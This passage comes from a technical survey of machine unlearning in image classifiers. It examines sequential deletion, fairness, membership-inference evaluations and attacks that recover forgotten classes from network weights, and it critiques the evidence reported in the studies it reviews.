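Most comparisons test a single deletion, but a company may receive deletion requests for years. Becker and Liebig noted that the logged updates can be subtracted in any order, but the damage adds up. In the set-up of Li and colleagues, one random image affects 0.5% of the batches. After 100 single-image requests, the developer would have subtracted about 40% of the updates.

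Fine-tuning can repair the damage, but the result then depends on the order of the deletion requests. In the earlier example, a parameter trained on the values 2, 10 and 2, with updates of +1.00, +4.50 and −1.75, and ended at 3.75. If one request asks to delete the 10 and another the last 2, the developer could fine-tune after each request with one step towards the remaining value, 2, using a learning rate of 0.5.

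| Order of the requests | No fine-tuning | One fine-tuning step after each request |
|---|---|---|
| The 10, then the last 2 | 1.00 | 2.19 |
| The last 2, then the 10 | 1.00 | 0.63 |

Without fine-tuning, both orders give 1.00, which is also the retrained value because no update after the first remains. With fine-tuning, the second subtraction removes a full logged update from a parameter that fine-tuning has already moved. Enough fine-tuning would bring the parameter to 2 in either order because this loss has a single minimum, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network.

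Logging the fine-tuning for later requests also takes up space. With 20 epochs after each request and batches of 256, the log for a ResNet-18 would grow by about 170 GB per request. With many requests, the fine-tuning logs could soon take up more space than the log of the original training.

Experiments with other methods show that when a network handles a sequence of forgetting requests, forgotten classes can return or accuracy on the remaining data can fall. In *UnAct* (2026), networks had to forget five classes one after another, in five random orders. With SSD, accuracy on the forgotten classes was back above 50% by the fifth request in every order. The paper's own method, which changes about ten times as many parameters, kept that accuracy below 3% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-20 (a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broader classes). But on CIFAR-20, its retain accuracy fell from 85.1% to 70.1%,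 while SSD's stayed at 85.7%.

The damage can be much worse over a longer sequence. *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026) removed nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes one at a time. Retraining reached 100% retain accuracy after the ninth removal, since only one possible label was left. One of the unlearning methods had a retain accuracy of 43.5% after the first removal and 1.5% after the ninth, which means it misclassified almost every image from the remaining class.

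Forgetting individual examples also gets harder with repetition. *AMUN* (2025) made a network forget 2% of its training data five times in a row, without adjusting the settings between requests. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), which describes the same experiment, reports that unlearning became less effective as the requests accumulated. Settings that suit the original model may no longer suit it after several rounds of unlearning.

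For simpler models, researchers can prove limits on the accumulated error. *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning* (2026) studies generalised linear models and corrects them with one Newton step per deletion, which accounts for the curvature of the loss. If the developer keeps a hidden copy of the model without added noise and starts each correction from it, the error stays under control even when the number of deletions is a fixed share of the data. Starting from the published, noisy model feeds the noise into later corrections. Neither Amnesiac unlearning nor UNSIR has a comparable guarantee.

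After several deletion requests, a model is the product of repeated training and unlearning. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) argues that before evaluating such a model, researchers must decide which reference model it should match. A network trained once from scratch on the remaining data may differ from one that went through the same rounds of fine-tuning but never saw the deleted examples.

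### Unequal effects on groups of people

Average accuracy can hide damage to particular groups, just as full subtraction left one of Gogineni and Nadimi's networks able to recognise nines but not sevens. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* examines this for groups of people by comparing Amnesiac unlearning, SISA and full retraining on three data sets, using a small network with one hidden layer. The network predicts whether people have a high income (Adult, 48,842 people), will open a savings deposit at a bank (Bank, 45,211) or will commit another crime (COMPAS, 7,215). The groups are defined by sex or race in Adult and COMPAS, and by age in Bank.

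The study uses four measures of fairness. Disparate impact divides the rate of favourable predictions in the disadvantaged group by the rate in the advantaged group, and statistical parity difference subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's. If a network predicts a high income for 15% of women and 30% of men, the ratio is 0.5 and the difference is −0.15. The other two measures compare the groups among people with the same actual outcome, so they depend on whether the predictions were right.

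When the researchers deleted the data of a random 1%, 5%, 10% or 20% of people, Amnesiac unlearning appeared the most likely of the three methods to make predictions less fair, and SISA the least. But the differences were unclear on Adult and COMPAS, and results for all three methods varied widely on Bank, where one outcome is much rarer than the other. The researchers concluded that random deletion had no clear effect on fairness.

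Deletion requests may come mostly from one group, so the researchers also deleted half of the advantaged group or half of the disadvantaged one. In these tests, Amnesiac unlearning stayed close to retraining on all the measures. SISA had the best disparate impact in nine of ten cases when it grouped the people likely to request deletion into the same portions of the data. Accuracy changed by less than five points with every method.

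The small change in accuracy is surprising for Amnesiac unlearning, because with ordinary batch sizes, subtracting the updates for a random 20% of the people should have left the network almost untrained. Fine-tuning may have restored it, or the log may have covered only part of the training. If fine-tuning restored most of the accuracy, the network would resemble one retrained on the same people, and the study would be weak evidence of how subtraction itself affects fairness.

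An unlearning method can also match the retrained model perfectly and still be unfair. If half of a disadvantaged group leaves the training data, the retrained model has fewer examples for learning about the rest of the group, and the unlearning method would copy any resulting bias.

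## What accuracy and membership tests show

Most of the comparisons so far use accuracy to measure forgetting, which depends only on whether the network's top answer is correct. Suppose two networks both misclassify a photograph of a ship, but one gives "ship" a probability of 0.45 and the other 0.01. Both answers count as wrong, although the first network may still contain traces of the photograph. Membership inference uses the probabilities, so it can detect such differences.

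### Shadow models

A network usually gives the correct label a higher probability on images from its training data than on new ones. To learn this difference, the attacker trains several networks of the same kind, called shadow models, on similar data. The attacker knows which images each shadow model trained on, so they can collect its outputs for both training images and unseen ones. They then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart and apply it to the target network's output for the image in question.

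Graves and colleagues used 16 shadow models, each trained, like the target network, on CIFAR-100 for ten epochs, and one attack classifier per class. They measured recall, the share of the targeted training images that the attack classified as training images.

| Stage | Continued training | Random relabelling | Amnesiac unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
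| After subtraction, before further training | 0.975 | 0.975 | 0 |
| After 1 epoch | 0.092 | 0 | 0 |
| After 2 epochs | 0.059 | 0 | 0 |
| After 3 epochs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two methods show no change in the second row because they had changed only the data set by then. Graves and colleagues count the zero immediately after subtraction as protection against the attack.

### Why zero recall is weak evidence

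An attack that labels every image a training image has a recall of 1 even though it is useless, because recall does not count false alarms. A useless attack can also have a recall of 0, if it never labels any image a training image. A recall of 0 could therefore mean that the network no longer recognises the deleted images, or that the attack no longer works on this network at all.

The second explanation is plausible here. The recall values in the table match 116, 11 and 7 out of 119, so the test probably covered 119 images or a multiple of that. Deleting 119 random images from 50,000 affects about 14% of the batches, assuming batches of 64, and accuracy in the same paper fell quickly once more than 1% of batches were removed. A badly damaged network is likely to be unsure about every image, so an attack that relies on confidence would classify retained images as unseen too. Graves and colleagues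 do not report the attack's recall on retained images after subtraction, which would have shown whether this happened.

The attack's recall would not normally be exactly zero on a network retrained without the 119 images. If the attack wrongly flags 5% of unseen images as training data, it should flag about six of the 119, and the chance of it flagging none is only about 0.2%, assuming the errors are independent. Unlearning should bring recall down to the attack's false-alarm rate, which the paper does not report.

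Continued training also reduced recall to zero after three epochs, which would count as complete forgetting if recall were the only test. However, model inversion on MNIST still partly worked after ten epochs.

The test would also miss the Streisand effect, in which forgetting an image makes it more noticeable. If networks trained without a photograph usually give its correct label a probability of 0.95, a probability of 0.01 suggests that somebody removed it. An attack trained to look for high confidence would still classify the photograph as absent from the training data.

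### Membership scores and distance to the retrained model

In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues tested whether a lower membership score means that Amnesiac unlearning has brought a network closer to the retrained one. They used the privacy risk score, which estimates the probability that an example was in the training data. Suppose the network's output for an image falls in a range that contains 30% of the outputs for training images and 10% of those for unseen images. If the image was equally likely beforehand to be a training image or an unseen one, its score is 0.75.

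One experiment used 27 sets of three networks: an original, the same network after Amnesiac unlearning, and a retrained one. The sets differed in learning rate, batch size and amount of training, and used ResNet-18 and VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each set, the experiment compared the unlearned network's score on the deleted data with its verification error.

The correlation between the two numbers was −0.29 on CIFAR-10 and −0.02 on CIFAR-100. If both measured how much of the data remained, they should rise and fall together. The CIFAR-10 correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation, and with at most 27 points it could easily be due to chance.

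Their experiments with single-gradient unlearning gave a similar result. The method roughly halved the membership score for networks trained without the standard deviation penalty. Adding the penalty lowered the verification error but had no consistent effect on the membership score.

Neither measure alone can show whether a network has forgotten the deleted data. Thudi and colleagues know of no scale for judging whether a verification error is small enough, and reordering a network's neurons can raise the error without changing any output. The membership score depends only on the output for the deleted example, so it can fall simply because the network has become less confident about everything.

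### A score based on uncertainty

Becker and Liebig wanted a measure that needs neither an attack nor a retrained model. Their efficacy score uses the gradients of the forget set $F$:

$$i(\theta; F) = \frac{1}{|F|} \sum_{(x,y) \in F} \lVert \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x) \rVert^2, \qquad \text{efficacy} = \frac{1}{i(\theta; F)}$$

Here $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives the correct label $y$ of image $x$. When the network has learned an image well, small changes to the parameters hardly affect this probability, so the gradient is short. A gradient of length 0.01 gives an efficacy of 10,000, while one of length 2 gives 0.25. Despite the name, a lower efficacy is supposed to mean better forgetting, because the network is less certain about the data.

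Computing the score takes one gradient for each forgotten image. Becker and Liebig proved an upper bound that needs only the gradient of the average loss. In their experiments, the bound was about ten times as high as the score but gave the same ranking of the methods.

They tested two hypotheses, that forgetting always lowers the score and that a lower score always means a less successful membership attack. The results for amnesiac unlearning contradicted both. Deleting a single image by subtraction sometimes raised the score above the original model's. With larger deletions, the score was below the original's, but it rose as they deleted more images, while the membership attack became less successful. With retraining and Fisher forgetting, the score and the attack's success fell together.

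Becker and Liebig attribute the rise under Amnesiac unlearning to the parameters moving back towards the untrained network. But that network contains nothing about the forget set, so moving towards it should not count as worse forgetting. The score measures how sensitive the network's answers are to its parameters, which differs from how much it has learned from the data. Becker and Liebig describe $i$ both as uncertainty, which should rise after forgetting, and as information about the data, which should fall.

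The score can also improve when little has changed. Fisher forgetting lowered it slightly in the experiments, although the network still classified every forgotten MNIST image correctly. For single images, the original models' scores ranged from $10^{-7}$ to $10^{13}$, so the measure is least reliable for the small deletions that Amnesiac unlearning handles best.

### A separate attack for each example

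Graves and colleagues' attack applies one rule to many images. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, call this a population attack and argue that it makes unlearning look safer than it is. A network can easily classify some images even if it wasn't trained on them, but others are hard to classify unless it has memorised them. A probability of 0.9 might be normal for a typical ship, but for an unusual one it might suggest that the network was trained on that image.

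Their stronger attack, U-LiRA, learns a separate rule for each image. The researchers train one group of shadow models on the image and then apply unlearning to remove it, and they train another group without the image. They convert the probability $p$ that each model assigns to the correct label into a logit, $\log(p/(1-p))$. They then fit a bell curve to each group's logits and calculate which curve makes the target network's logit more likely.

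For example, suppose the logits average 1 (a probability of 0.73) after unlearning and 3 (0.95) in networks that never saw the image, both with a standard deviation of 1. If the target network's logit is 0.5 (0.62), that value is about 20 times as likely after unlearning as in a network that never saw the image. The attack therefore gives about 95% confidence that the network has unlearned the image. A population attack that checks for high-confidence predictions would probably have classified the image as unseen.

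Hayes and colleagues trained 256 ResNet-18 networks on random halves of the CIFAR-10 training set. From each network, they unlearned 40 different forget sets of 200 images from one class, which gave 10,240 unlearned models for each method. They used half of these models to build the attack and the other half to test it. The seven methods included NegGrad, NegGrad+, SCRUB, continued training on the retain set and a version of continued training that pushes many weights towards zero. They did not test Amnesiac unlearning or UNSIR. Amnesiac unlearning would need a separate log for each of the 256 networks, and UNSIR removes only whole classes.

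Before unlearning, a population attack and U-LiRA were both more than 78% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. After SCRUB or the weight-reducing method, the population attack was less than 55% accurate. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large as the population attack's, so if the population attack were 54% accurate, U-LiRA would be 58% to 62% accurate. The two attacks ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order, so the simpler population attack may still be useful for comparing methods.

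Results for individual images varied widely around these averages. Every method made some forgotten images easier to identify after unlearning than before. Unlearning also affected people who had not asked for deletion. After NegGrad+, the attack did better on nearly 70% of the retained images from that class. NegGrad+ trains further on the retain set, which can make the network memorise those images more strongly.

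Chance also affects the result. Hayes and colleagues used SCRUB to unlearn one image from 100 networks that differed only in the order of their training batches. The attack gave an average probability above 0.9 that the image had been in the training data, but it was wrong for ten of the networks. A test on one unlearned network can therefore give a misleading impression of the method.

The researchers repeated the test on PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary examples plus 100 random strings, 100 questions with private information in the answers, and 100 questions with false or harmful answers. They tried to remove each group of 100 with NegGrad or with continued training on the rest. The U-LiRA attack stayed above 80% accuracy on the private answers and on the false or harmful ones. For the random strings, continued training sharply lowered the attack's accuracy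 by the second epoch, but more training raised it again. By then the model assigned the strings a lower probability than a model that had never seen them would, so the attacker could identify them by their unusually high loss.

Hayes and colleagues also tried stopping NegGrad separately for each random string, once the string's loss passed the average for models that had never seen it. The attack was still right more than 75% of the time. Gradient ascent on the remaining strings kept raising the loss on the strings already dropped, probably because the model was learning to assign low probability to any random string.

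U-LiRA can also fail, because it assumes that the outputs follow a bell curve, and they do not always do so. In a constructed example where the unlearned models' outputs formed two peaks, U-LiRA was right about 58% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for a method that did not assume a bell curve. An unlearning method that defeats U-LiRA may therefore still leak information to a better attack.

### Rare but certain identifications

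An attack's average accuracy can also hide serious harm to a few people. An attack that identifies 5% of the deleted examples and 5% of the unseen ones with certainty, and guesses the rest, is right only 52.5% of the time. In *Gone but Not Forgotten*, Grimes, Abidi and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how many members an attack finds while raising very few false alarms. They criticise accuracy and recall as average-case measures that reveal little about the people most at risk.

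Attacks tailored to each example take a lot of computation. Grimes and colleagues estimate that the version in the paper that introduced SCRUB needs more than 2.5 million unlearning runs for each method tested. They propose a weaker version that needs only one unlearning run and no new shadow models for each image. They tested random relabelling, continued training, SCRUB and SSD with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, but not plain gradient ascent, Amnesiac unlearning or UNSIR. They report that methods that resisted a simple attack did not always resist a stronger one, but they give no success rates for the attacks.

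They also chose each method's settings partly by how close the simple attack's accuracy came to 50%. A method tuned this way will tend to pass the simple attack whether or not it has removed the information, so the stronger attack is a more informative test.

Another attack compares the network's outputs before and after unlearning. The comparison can reveal more about the deleted data than the original network's outputs alone, even if the developer retrains from scratch, because the differences help identify what was removed. In early results, only some methods resisted this attack better than retraining did, and Grimes and colleagues had not found any that leaked more than the original network.

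### Using an attack to refute a guarantee

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, use membership inference to test the $\varepsilon$ in certified unlearning. In each run, they add a random half of a pool of candidate examples to the training data, train a network and unlearn that half. An attacker then guesses which candidates the network had trained on. The attacker knows the starting parameters and the order of the data, and has studied earlier runs. A small $\varepsilon$ limits how often the guesses can be right, so a high success rate gives a lower bound on $\varepsilon$ with 95% confidence.

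They applied the test to a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-100 and to a network that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. For CIFAR-100, they drew the candidates either at random or mostly from different classes than the retained images. The table shows the lower bounds for three methods that have no valid guarantee for these networks.

| Method | CIFAR-100, random | CIFAR-100, different classes | Shakespeare |
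|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, then fine-tuning | 79.5 | 86 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set only | 81.5 | 84 | 16.06 |
| Correction using the curvature of the loss | 142.5 | 10 | 4.18 |

On CIFAR-100, two epochs of ascent before fine-tuning gave almost the same result as fine-tuning alone. The curvature-based correction has a proven guarantee for convex losses, but the high bound shows that the guarantee does not hold for this network.

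The bound of 79.5 covers the whole forget set of 2,250 images, and small leaks about many images add up, so it does not mean that the attacker could identify every image. By a rough calculation from the researchers' formula, an attacker could reach that bound by getting about two-thirds of the 3,000 guesses in each run right. The Shakespeare figure for ascent is harder to interpret, because a bound near zero can result from either good forgetting or a weak attack.

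Two certified methods, rewinding with noise and the method that repeatedly shortens the parameter vector and adds noise, had much smaller bounds. For the second method, the bound stayed near zero even when the guaranteed $\varepsilon$ was 100,000, which allows almost any leak. But Sarmasarkar and colleagues tested it with six batches of 750 images instead of 4,500 single images. In that setup, with 100 runs, their formula cannot give a bound above about 3.2, even if every guess is right. The low result is evidence that the attack failed, but the gap between 0 and 79.5 exaggerates how much better the certified method is.

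### Whether the parameters can prove a deletion

All these tests look for traces of the deleted data in a network's behaviour or parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody can prove a deletion this way, because different data can produce the same parameters. A training step depends only on the average gradient of its batch, and another batch may have the same average.

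In the one-parameter model used earlier, if the parameter is at 1 and the batch contains 10 and 2, the average gradient is −5. A batch containing 5 and 7 gives the same gradient and therefore the same step. A developer who has to delete the 10 could leave the model unchanged and claim that the step used 5 and 7. Thudi and colleagues call this forging, and report that it is possible for standard networks and data sets if the verifier allows a small error at each step. The verifier has to allow some error because rounding differs between computers.

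A full training record does not solve the problem, because even if a verifier could repeat every step from the saved parameters and the listed data, the developer could have replaced the deleted examples in the list with others that give nearly the same updates. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of the procedure that produced the model. A developer would need to use a procedure that removes the data's influence and let outsiders inspect the evidence that it did so.

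The argument is strongest against definitions that require only that training without the data could have produced the same parameters. Exact unlearning compares probabilities instead, and random sampling might be very unlikely to reproduce a forged sequence of batches. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could choose the batches so that the probabilities match too. An auditor could prevent this by fixing the sampling method in advance, but would then be checking the procedure again.

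Researchers who audit a model's behaviour accept that a test cannot prove deletion but can refute a false claim of it. If an attacker repeatedly picks out the deleted examples, the leak is still harmful even if other data could have produced the same parameters. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) also describes definitions of unlearning based on a retrained model as generally impossible to audit. It replaces them with a statistical test of whether the model's outputs are independent of the information to be removed.

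The two positions are closer than they seem. The audit by Sarmasarkar and colleagues tests an unlearning procedure by running training and unlearning many times and examining the resulting models, so a customer with access to only one finished model could not carry it out. Proof that a company followed its procedure would not establish that the data's influence is gone either, because the procedure may leave some of it in place, as Amnesiac unlearning does.

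## Whether forgotten classes can be recovered from the weights

A membership test only examines a network's answers, but anyone who has the weights can also change them, for example by training the network a little further to see whether a forgotten class comes back. If the network relearns the class faster than one that never saw it could learn it, the weights probably still held some of what the original model had learned.

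### Relearn time

Tarun and colleagues used this idea to test UNSIR. They define relearn time as the number of epochs an unlearned network needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the forget set. In each epoch, the network trains on 500 random images from the full training set. If it has forgotten one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, about 50 of those images belong to the forgotten class. The table gives relearn times in epochs. "Fine-tuning" is the original model after further training on the retain set.

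| Network | Classes forgotten | Retrained | UNSIR | NegGrad | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1 | 77 | 90 | 54 | 8 |
| ResNet-18 | 2 | over 100 | over 100 | 7 | 10 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | over 100 | over 100 | 18 | 13 |
| ResNet-18 | 7 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 0 |
| AllCNN | 1 | over 100 | over 100 | 18 | 12 |
| AllCNN | 2 | over 100 | 74 | 7 | 6 |
| AllCNN | 4 | over 100 | over 100 | 24 | 4 |
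| AllCNN | 7 | over 100 | over 100 | over 100 | 0 |

The test detects failures that accuracy on the forgotten classes doesn't show. After NegGrad, a ResNet-18 recognised only 0.05% of the images from two forgotten classes, but it relearned them in seven epochs. After fine-tuning, relearning seven classes took no time because the model had never forgotten them. After NegGrad removed seven classes, the ResNet-18 had only 31.87% accuracy on the three remaining classes, about what guessing among them would give. NegGrad's relearn times were long because the model had to relearn almost everything, so they don't indicate successful unlearning.

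A network can be slow to relearn a class for reasons unrelated to how much it has forgotten, so UNSIR's relearn time of 90 epochs, compared with 77 for the retrained model, doesn't establish that UNSIR erased more. Tarun and colleagues treat a longer relearn time as a sign of more thorough erasure, but the retrained model is the standard for unlearning. UNSIR trains the network to give the forgotten label to noise, and relearning may have to undo that first. The network was also less accurate than the retrained one on the retained classes, so it may have been slower to learn anything.

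The difference of 13 epochs could also be due to chance, since Tarun and colleagues do not report the spread of relearn times. Lanyon and colleagues (2025), who compared UNSIR with several other methods, recommend unlearning from original models trained with several random seeds instead of the usual one.

However, an AllCNN that forgot two classes relearned them in 74 epochs after UNSIR, while the retrained network needed more than 100, which suggests that UNSIR had left some information about them in the weights. In the other six rows, both networks took more than 100 epochs, so the cut-off hides any difference between them. Tarun and colleagues did not measure relearn time for the Vision Transformer that still recognised up to 26% of its forgotten faces. They expected it to be short because the network had learned the faces in only five epochs.

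Relearn time is only an upper limit on the effort needed to recover a forgotten class. If one training recipe needs 90 epochs, another with a different learning rate or choice of layers might need only one. Some developers may also design their unlearning methods to do well on this test. The method in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) repeatedly mixes a network's weights with random ones, shrinking the old weights and adding noise to them. A network that relearns slowly under ordinary training may still be vulnerable to an attack that needs no training.

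Ha, Park and Yoon (2026), in *Unlearning's Blind Spots*, tested two attacks for restoring a forgotten class in unlearned image classifiers. Training for one epoch on a few images of the class mostly failed, and where it partly worked, it seriously damaged the rest of the network. Calculating new weights for the last layer directly from a few images restored the class in many of the same networks.

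### How a class can disappear from the last layer only

An image classifier has two parts. Most of its layers turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers, its features $\phi(x)$. The last layer then gives each label $k$ a score:

$$z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the label's list of weights and $b_k$ is a constant called the bias. A developer can stop the network from ever choosing a label by lowering that label's bias, without changing any of the features.

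Suppose a network classifies three animals using two features. Cats have the features (1, 0), dogs (0, 1) and foxes (0.6, 0.8). The last layer uses these numbers as the weights for the three labels, and every bias is zero. The developer then lowers the bias for "fox" to −5.

| Image | Cat score | Dog score | Fox score before | Fox score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | −4.4 |
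| Dog | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −4.2 |
| Fox | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −4.0 |

The network now classifies every fox as a dog and still gets the cats and dogs right. Foxes still have distinct features, however, even though the network's accuracy looks like perfect unlearning. Anyone with the weights and one photograph of a fox can recover the class by running the photograph through the network, using its features, (0.6, 0.8), as the fox label's new weights, and setting the label's bias back to zero.

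Jeon, Jeung and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric for Strong Unlearning*, did something similar to a real network to show how easily such a change passes the usual tests. They froze every layer of a ResNet-18 except the last, then trained the last layer to reproduce the original model's outputs with one CIFAR-10 class left out. This took 6.2 seconds. Accuracy on the class fell to zero, and the model's result on a membership test was closer to the retrained model's than that of any of five established methods, including gradient ascent and random relabelling.

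Jeon and colleagues replaced the last layer of several unlearned networks with random weights to test whether the earlier layers still held information about the forgotten class. They froze those earlier layers and trained the new last layer on 2% of the training data, including some images of the forgotten class. The network unlearned by random relabelling then recognised more than 82% of the class's test images, compared with at most 41% for the retrained model. The retrained model had learned its features only from the other nine classes, but these were enough to recognise many images of the forgotten class. The evidence of leftover information is therefore the gap between the two networks, not the 82% alone.

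They also estimated how much the features in each block of layers reveal about whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. They scaled the total across blocks so that the retrained model scores 0 and the original model scores 1. On CIFAR-10, random relabelling scored 0.830, gradient ascent 0.334 and SCRUB −0.056. When a larger network forgot five classes of ImageNet, random relabelling scored 1.002, almost the same as the original model. Gradient ascent scored 0.328, but SCRUB did worse than on CIFAR-10, scoring 0.517.

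*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compares the features of the original model with those of a model retrained without the forgotten class. In the original model, the features of forgotten and retained classes vary in similar ways. In the retrained model, the features of the forgotten class collapse into fewer directions, and a simplified description fitted to the retained images describes them badly. The difference is weaker when the model forgets individual examples, which resemble other images that stay in the training data.

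### Restoring a class from five images

Ha and colleagues call their method the Prototypical Relearning Attack. The attacker needs the weights and a few images of the forgotten class, which in the case of a person could come from social media. The attacker runs $n$ images through the network and averages their features to get a prototype $p$:

$$p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi(x_i), \qquad w_{\text{new}} = \alpha \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert} + (1-\alpha)\, w_{\text{unlearned}}$$

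The new weights for the forgotten label combine the prototype, scaled to length one, with the weights left by unlearning. The bias moves towards zero in the same proportion. Ha and colleagues used five images and chose $\alpha$ so that accuracy on the retain set fell by no more than one percentage point, since a larger drop might alert the network's owner.

They tested nine unlearning methods on ResNet-18, removing one class from CIFAR-10 and ten from CIFAR-100. The table gives the results for four of the methods, averaged over three runs.

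| Method | CIFAR-10 forget set: before attack | CIFAR-10 forget set: after attack | CIFAR-10 retain set: before attack | CIFAR-100 forget set: after attack | CIFAR-100 retain set: before attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 58.70% | 100% | 44.58% | 99.99% |
| Random relabelling | 0.84% | 64.08% | 99.50% | 30.18% | 23.58% |
| NegGrad | 0.18% | 2.54% | 87.73% | 10.98% | 16.37% |
| SalUn | 0% | 95.34% | 98.18% | 11.70% | 22.89% |
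| Fisher | 0.12% | 23.92% | 93.99% | 96.74% | 99.93% |

The attack reached 58.70% accuracy on the class in a CIFAR-10 network that had never been trained on it. Accuracy after random relabelling was only about five points higher, at 64.08%, which is weak evidence that the weights still held information about the class. The 95.34% after SalUn is much stronger evidence. On CIFAR-100, three of the four methods ruined the network's accuracy, so their low recovery shows little about forgetting. Fisher forgetting preserved the network's accuracy, but the attack restored nearly all of the forgotten classes.

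NegGrad's 2.54% on CIFAR-10 is far below the retrained model's figure. NegGrad seems to have destroyed features that the retrained model had, and it lowered the network's accuracy on the retain set by 12 points.

Ha and colleagues count any lower recovery as better. Their defence, Spotter, trains the network to scatter the features of the forgotten class. In the example with three animals, half of the foxes might get the features of cats and the other half those of dogs, and then no set of weights could pick out the foxes. With Spotter, recovery on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.24%. This protects against the attack, but the network no longer matches a retrained model, because a network that never had the data could relearn the class much more easily.

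### Restoring a class without any images

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, wanted a test in which the attacker brings no information about the class. Their Source-Free Relearning Audit uses only the unlearned network's weights and the identity of the forgotten label. It works on made-up features instead of images:

1. Draw random lists of numbers from a normal distribution, each as long as the network's list of features, and let the last layer classify them.
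2. For each retained class, keep the lists that the last layer assigns to it most confidently, with that class as their label.
3. Also keep the lists it assigns to the class least confidently, but give these the forgotten label.
4. Freeze the rest of the network and train the last layer on both groups.

The low-confidence lists lie near the boundaries between classes. If unlearning only moved the boundaries and left the features unchanged, real images of the forgotten class may lie near them too. Dehghani and colleagues prove that if the average list points in a sufficiently similar direction to the class's average features, one training step on the relabelled lists raises the forgotten label's score relative to the others, on average over real images of the class. The proof covers only that one step. The lists do not have to look like real features, and the audit does not reconstruct any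 training image.

They tested ten methods, removing one class at a time. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, averaged over ten choices of class.

| Method | CIFAR-10: before | CIFAR-10: after | CIFAR-100: before | CIFAR-100: after | TinyImageNet: before | TinyImageNet: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0% | 32.72% | 0% | 46.70% | 0% | 39.40% |
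| NegGrad | 7.52% | 56.76% | 1.40% | 64.90% | 0.40% | 33.60% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.01% | 23.07% | 0.20% | 69.30% | 1.20% | 30.60% |
| Random relabelling | 12.84% | 71.57% | 2.70% | 81.90% | 0.80% | 49.60% |

The audit "restored" a third or more of the images even in retrained networks. It restored more after random relabelling than after retraining on all three data sets, by 39, 35 and 10 points, so random relabelling probably left some structure behind. It also restored more after NegGrad (gradient ascent) on two data sets, and after NegGrad+, which also trains on retained data, only on CIFAR-100. In the retrained, NegGrad and NegGrad+ networks, the audit lowered accuracy on the retained classes by one to three points on CIFAR-10 and by five to eight points on the other data sets.

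Dehghani and colleagues combine recovery of the forgotten class and damage to the other classes into a relearning score. If accuracy on the forgotten class rises from 0% to 50% while accuracy on the others falls by 10 points, the two parts are 0.5 and 0.9, and the score is their harmonic mean, 0.64. They subtract the retrained model's score for the same class to get the excess recovery, and report the largest excess among the ten classes. The average recovery is a safer guide, because the largest of ten varying differences will often be positive by chance. NegGrad+, for example, has an excess of +0.11 on CIFAR-10, even though its average recovery was almost ten points below the control.

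They also repeated the five-image attack on their own CIFAR-10 networks. It restored 10.51% accuracy in the retrained networks (Ha and colleagues had measured 58.70%), 24.95% after NegGrad (2.54%) and 41.54% after random relabelling (64.08%). The choice of $\alpha$ might explain the gap between 10.51% and 58.70% in the retrained networks. One study used the forgotten training images and the other used test images, but this cannot explain that gap because a retrained network has seen neither.

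For NegGrad, the strength of the ascent is a likely reason. Test accuracy on the retained classes fell by about 13 points in Ha and colleagues' experiment, but by less than five in Dehghani and colleagues' experiment. Gentler ascent does less damage to the retained classes and probably leaves more of the forgotten class's features intact.

### What this suggests about Amnesiac unlearning and UNSIR

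Neither study tested UNSIR or the subtraction of logged updates, so there is no direct evidence of how well these attacks would work on either method. The figures for random relabelling do not measure how well the attacks would work on subtraction.

UNSIR may leave features behind, because Song and colleagues found that it mainly changed the last layer. Tarun and colleagues used a much higher learning rate for the last layer of their pre-trained ResNet-18 than for the other layers, which would tend to concentrate the changes there. Their CIFAR-10 networks had one learning rate throughout and moved far from the original weights, so more of the features may have changed in those networks, although the distance does not show which ones.

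Whether a forgotten class can be recovered after Amnesiac unlearning should depend on how many updates the developer subtracts. If the developer subtracts nearly all of them, the network is almost untrained and has to learn new features from the retained images, so recovery should be about as hard as from a retrained model. If the log covers only part of the training, most of the features may survive.

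Developers could check whether a forgotten class can be recovered, since both attacks work on any finished classifier. A developer who has already deleted the forget set could still use the audit by Dehghani and colleagues, but would need some images of the class to measure the result.

### Recovery through retained data

The attacks described so far deliberately rebuild the forgotten class. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that forgotten examples can also return during ordinary training on the data the developer kept. Other researchers had seen similar recovery in language models, but it is hard to determine what a language model should still know after unlearning. Siddiqui and colleagues therefore studied the forgetting of individual examples in small image classifiers, which they could compare with a model retrained without those examples.

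They made ResNet-18 networks forget 500 CIFAR-10 images, either from the aeroplane class alone or from all classes. They picked unusual images because a retrained network recognises nearly all typical ones anyway. The retrained network classified about half of the unusual aeroplanes correctly.

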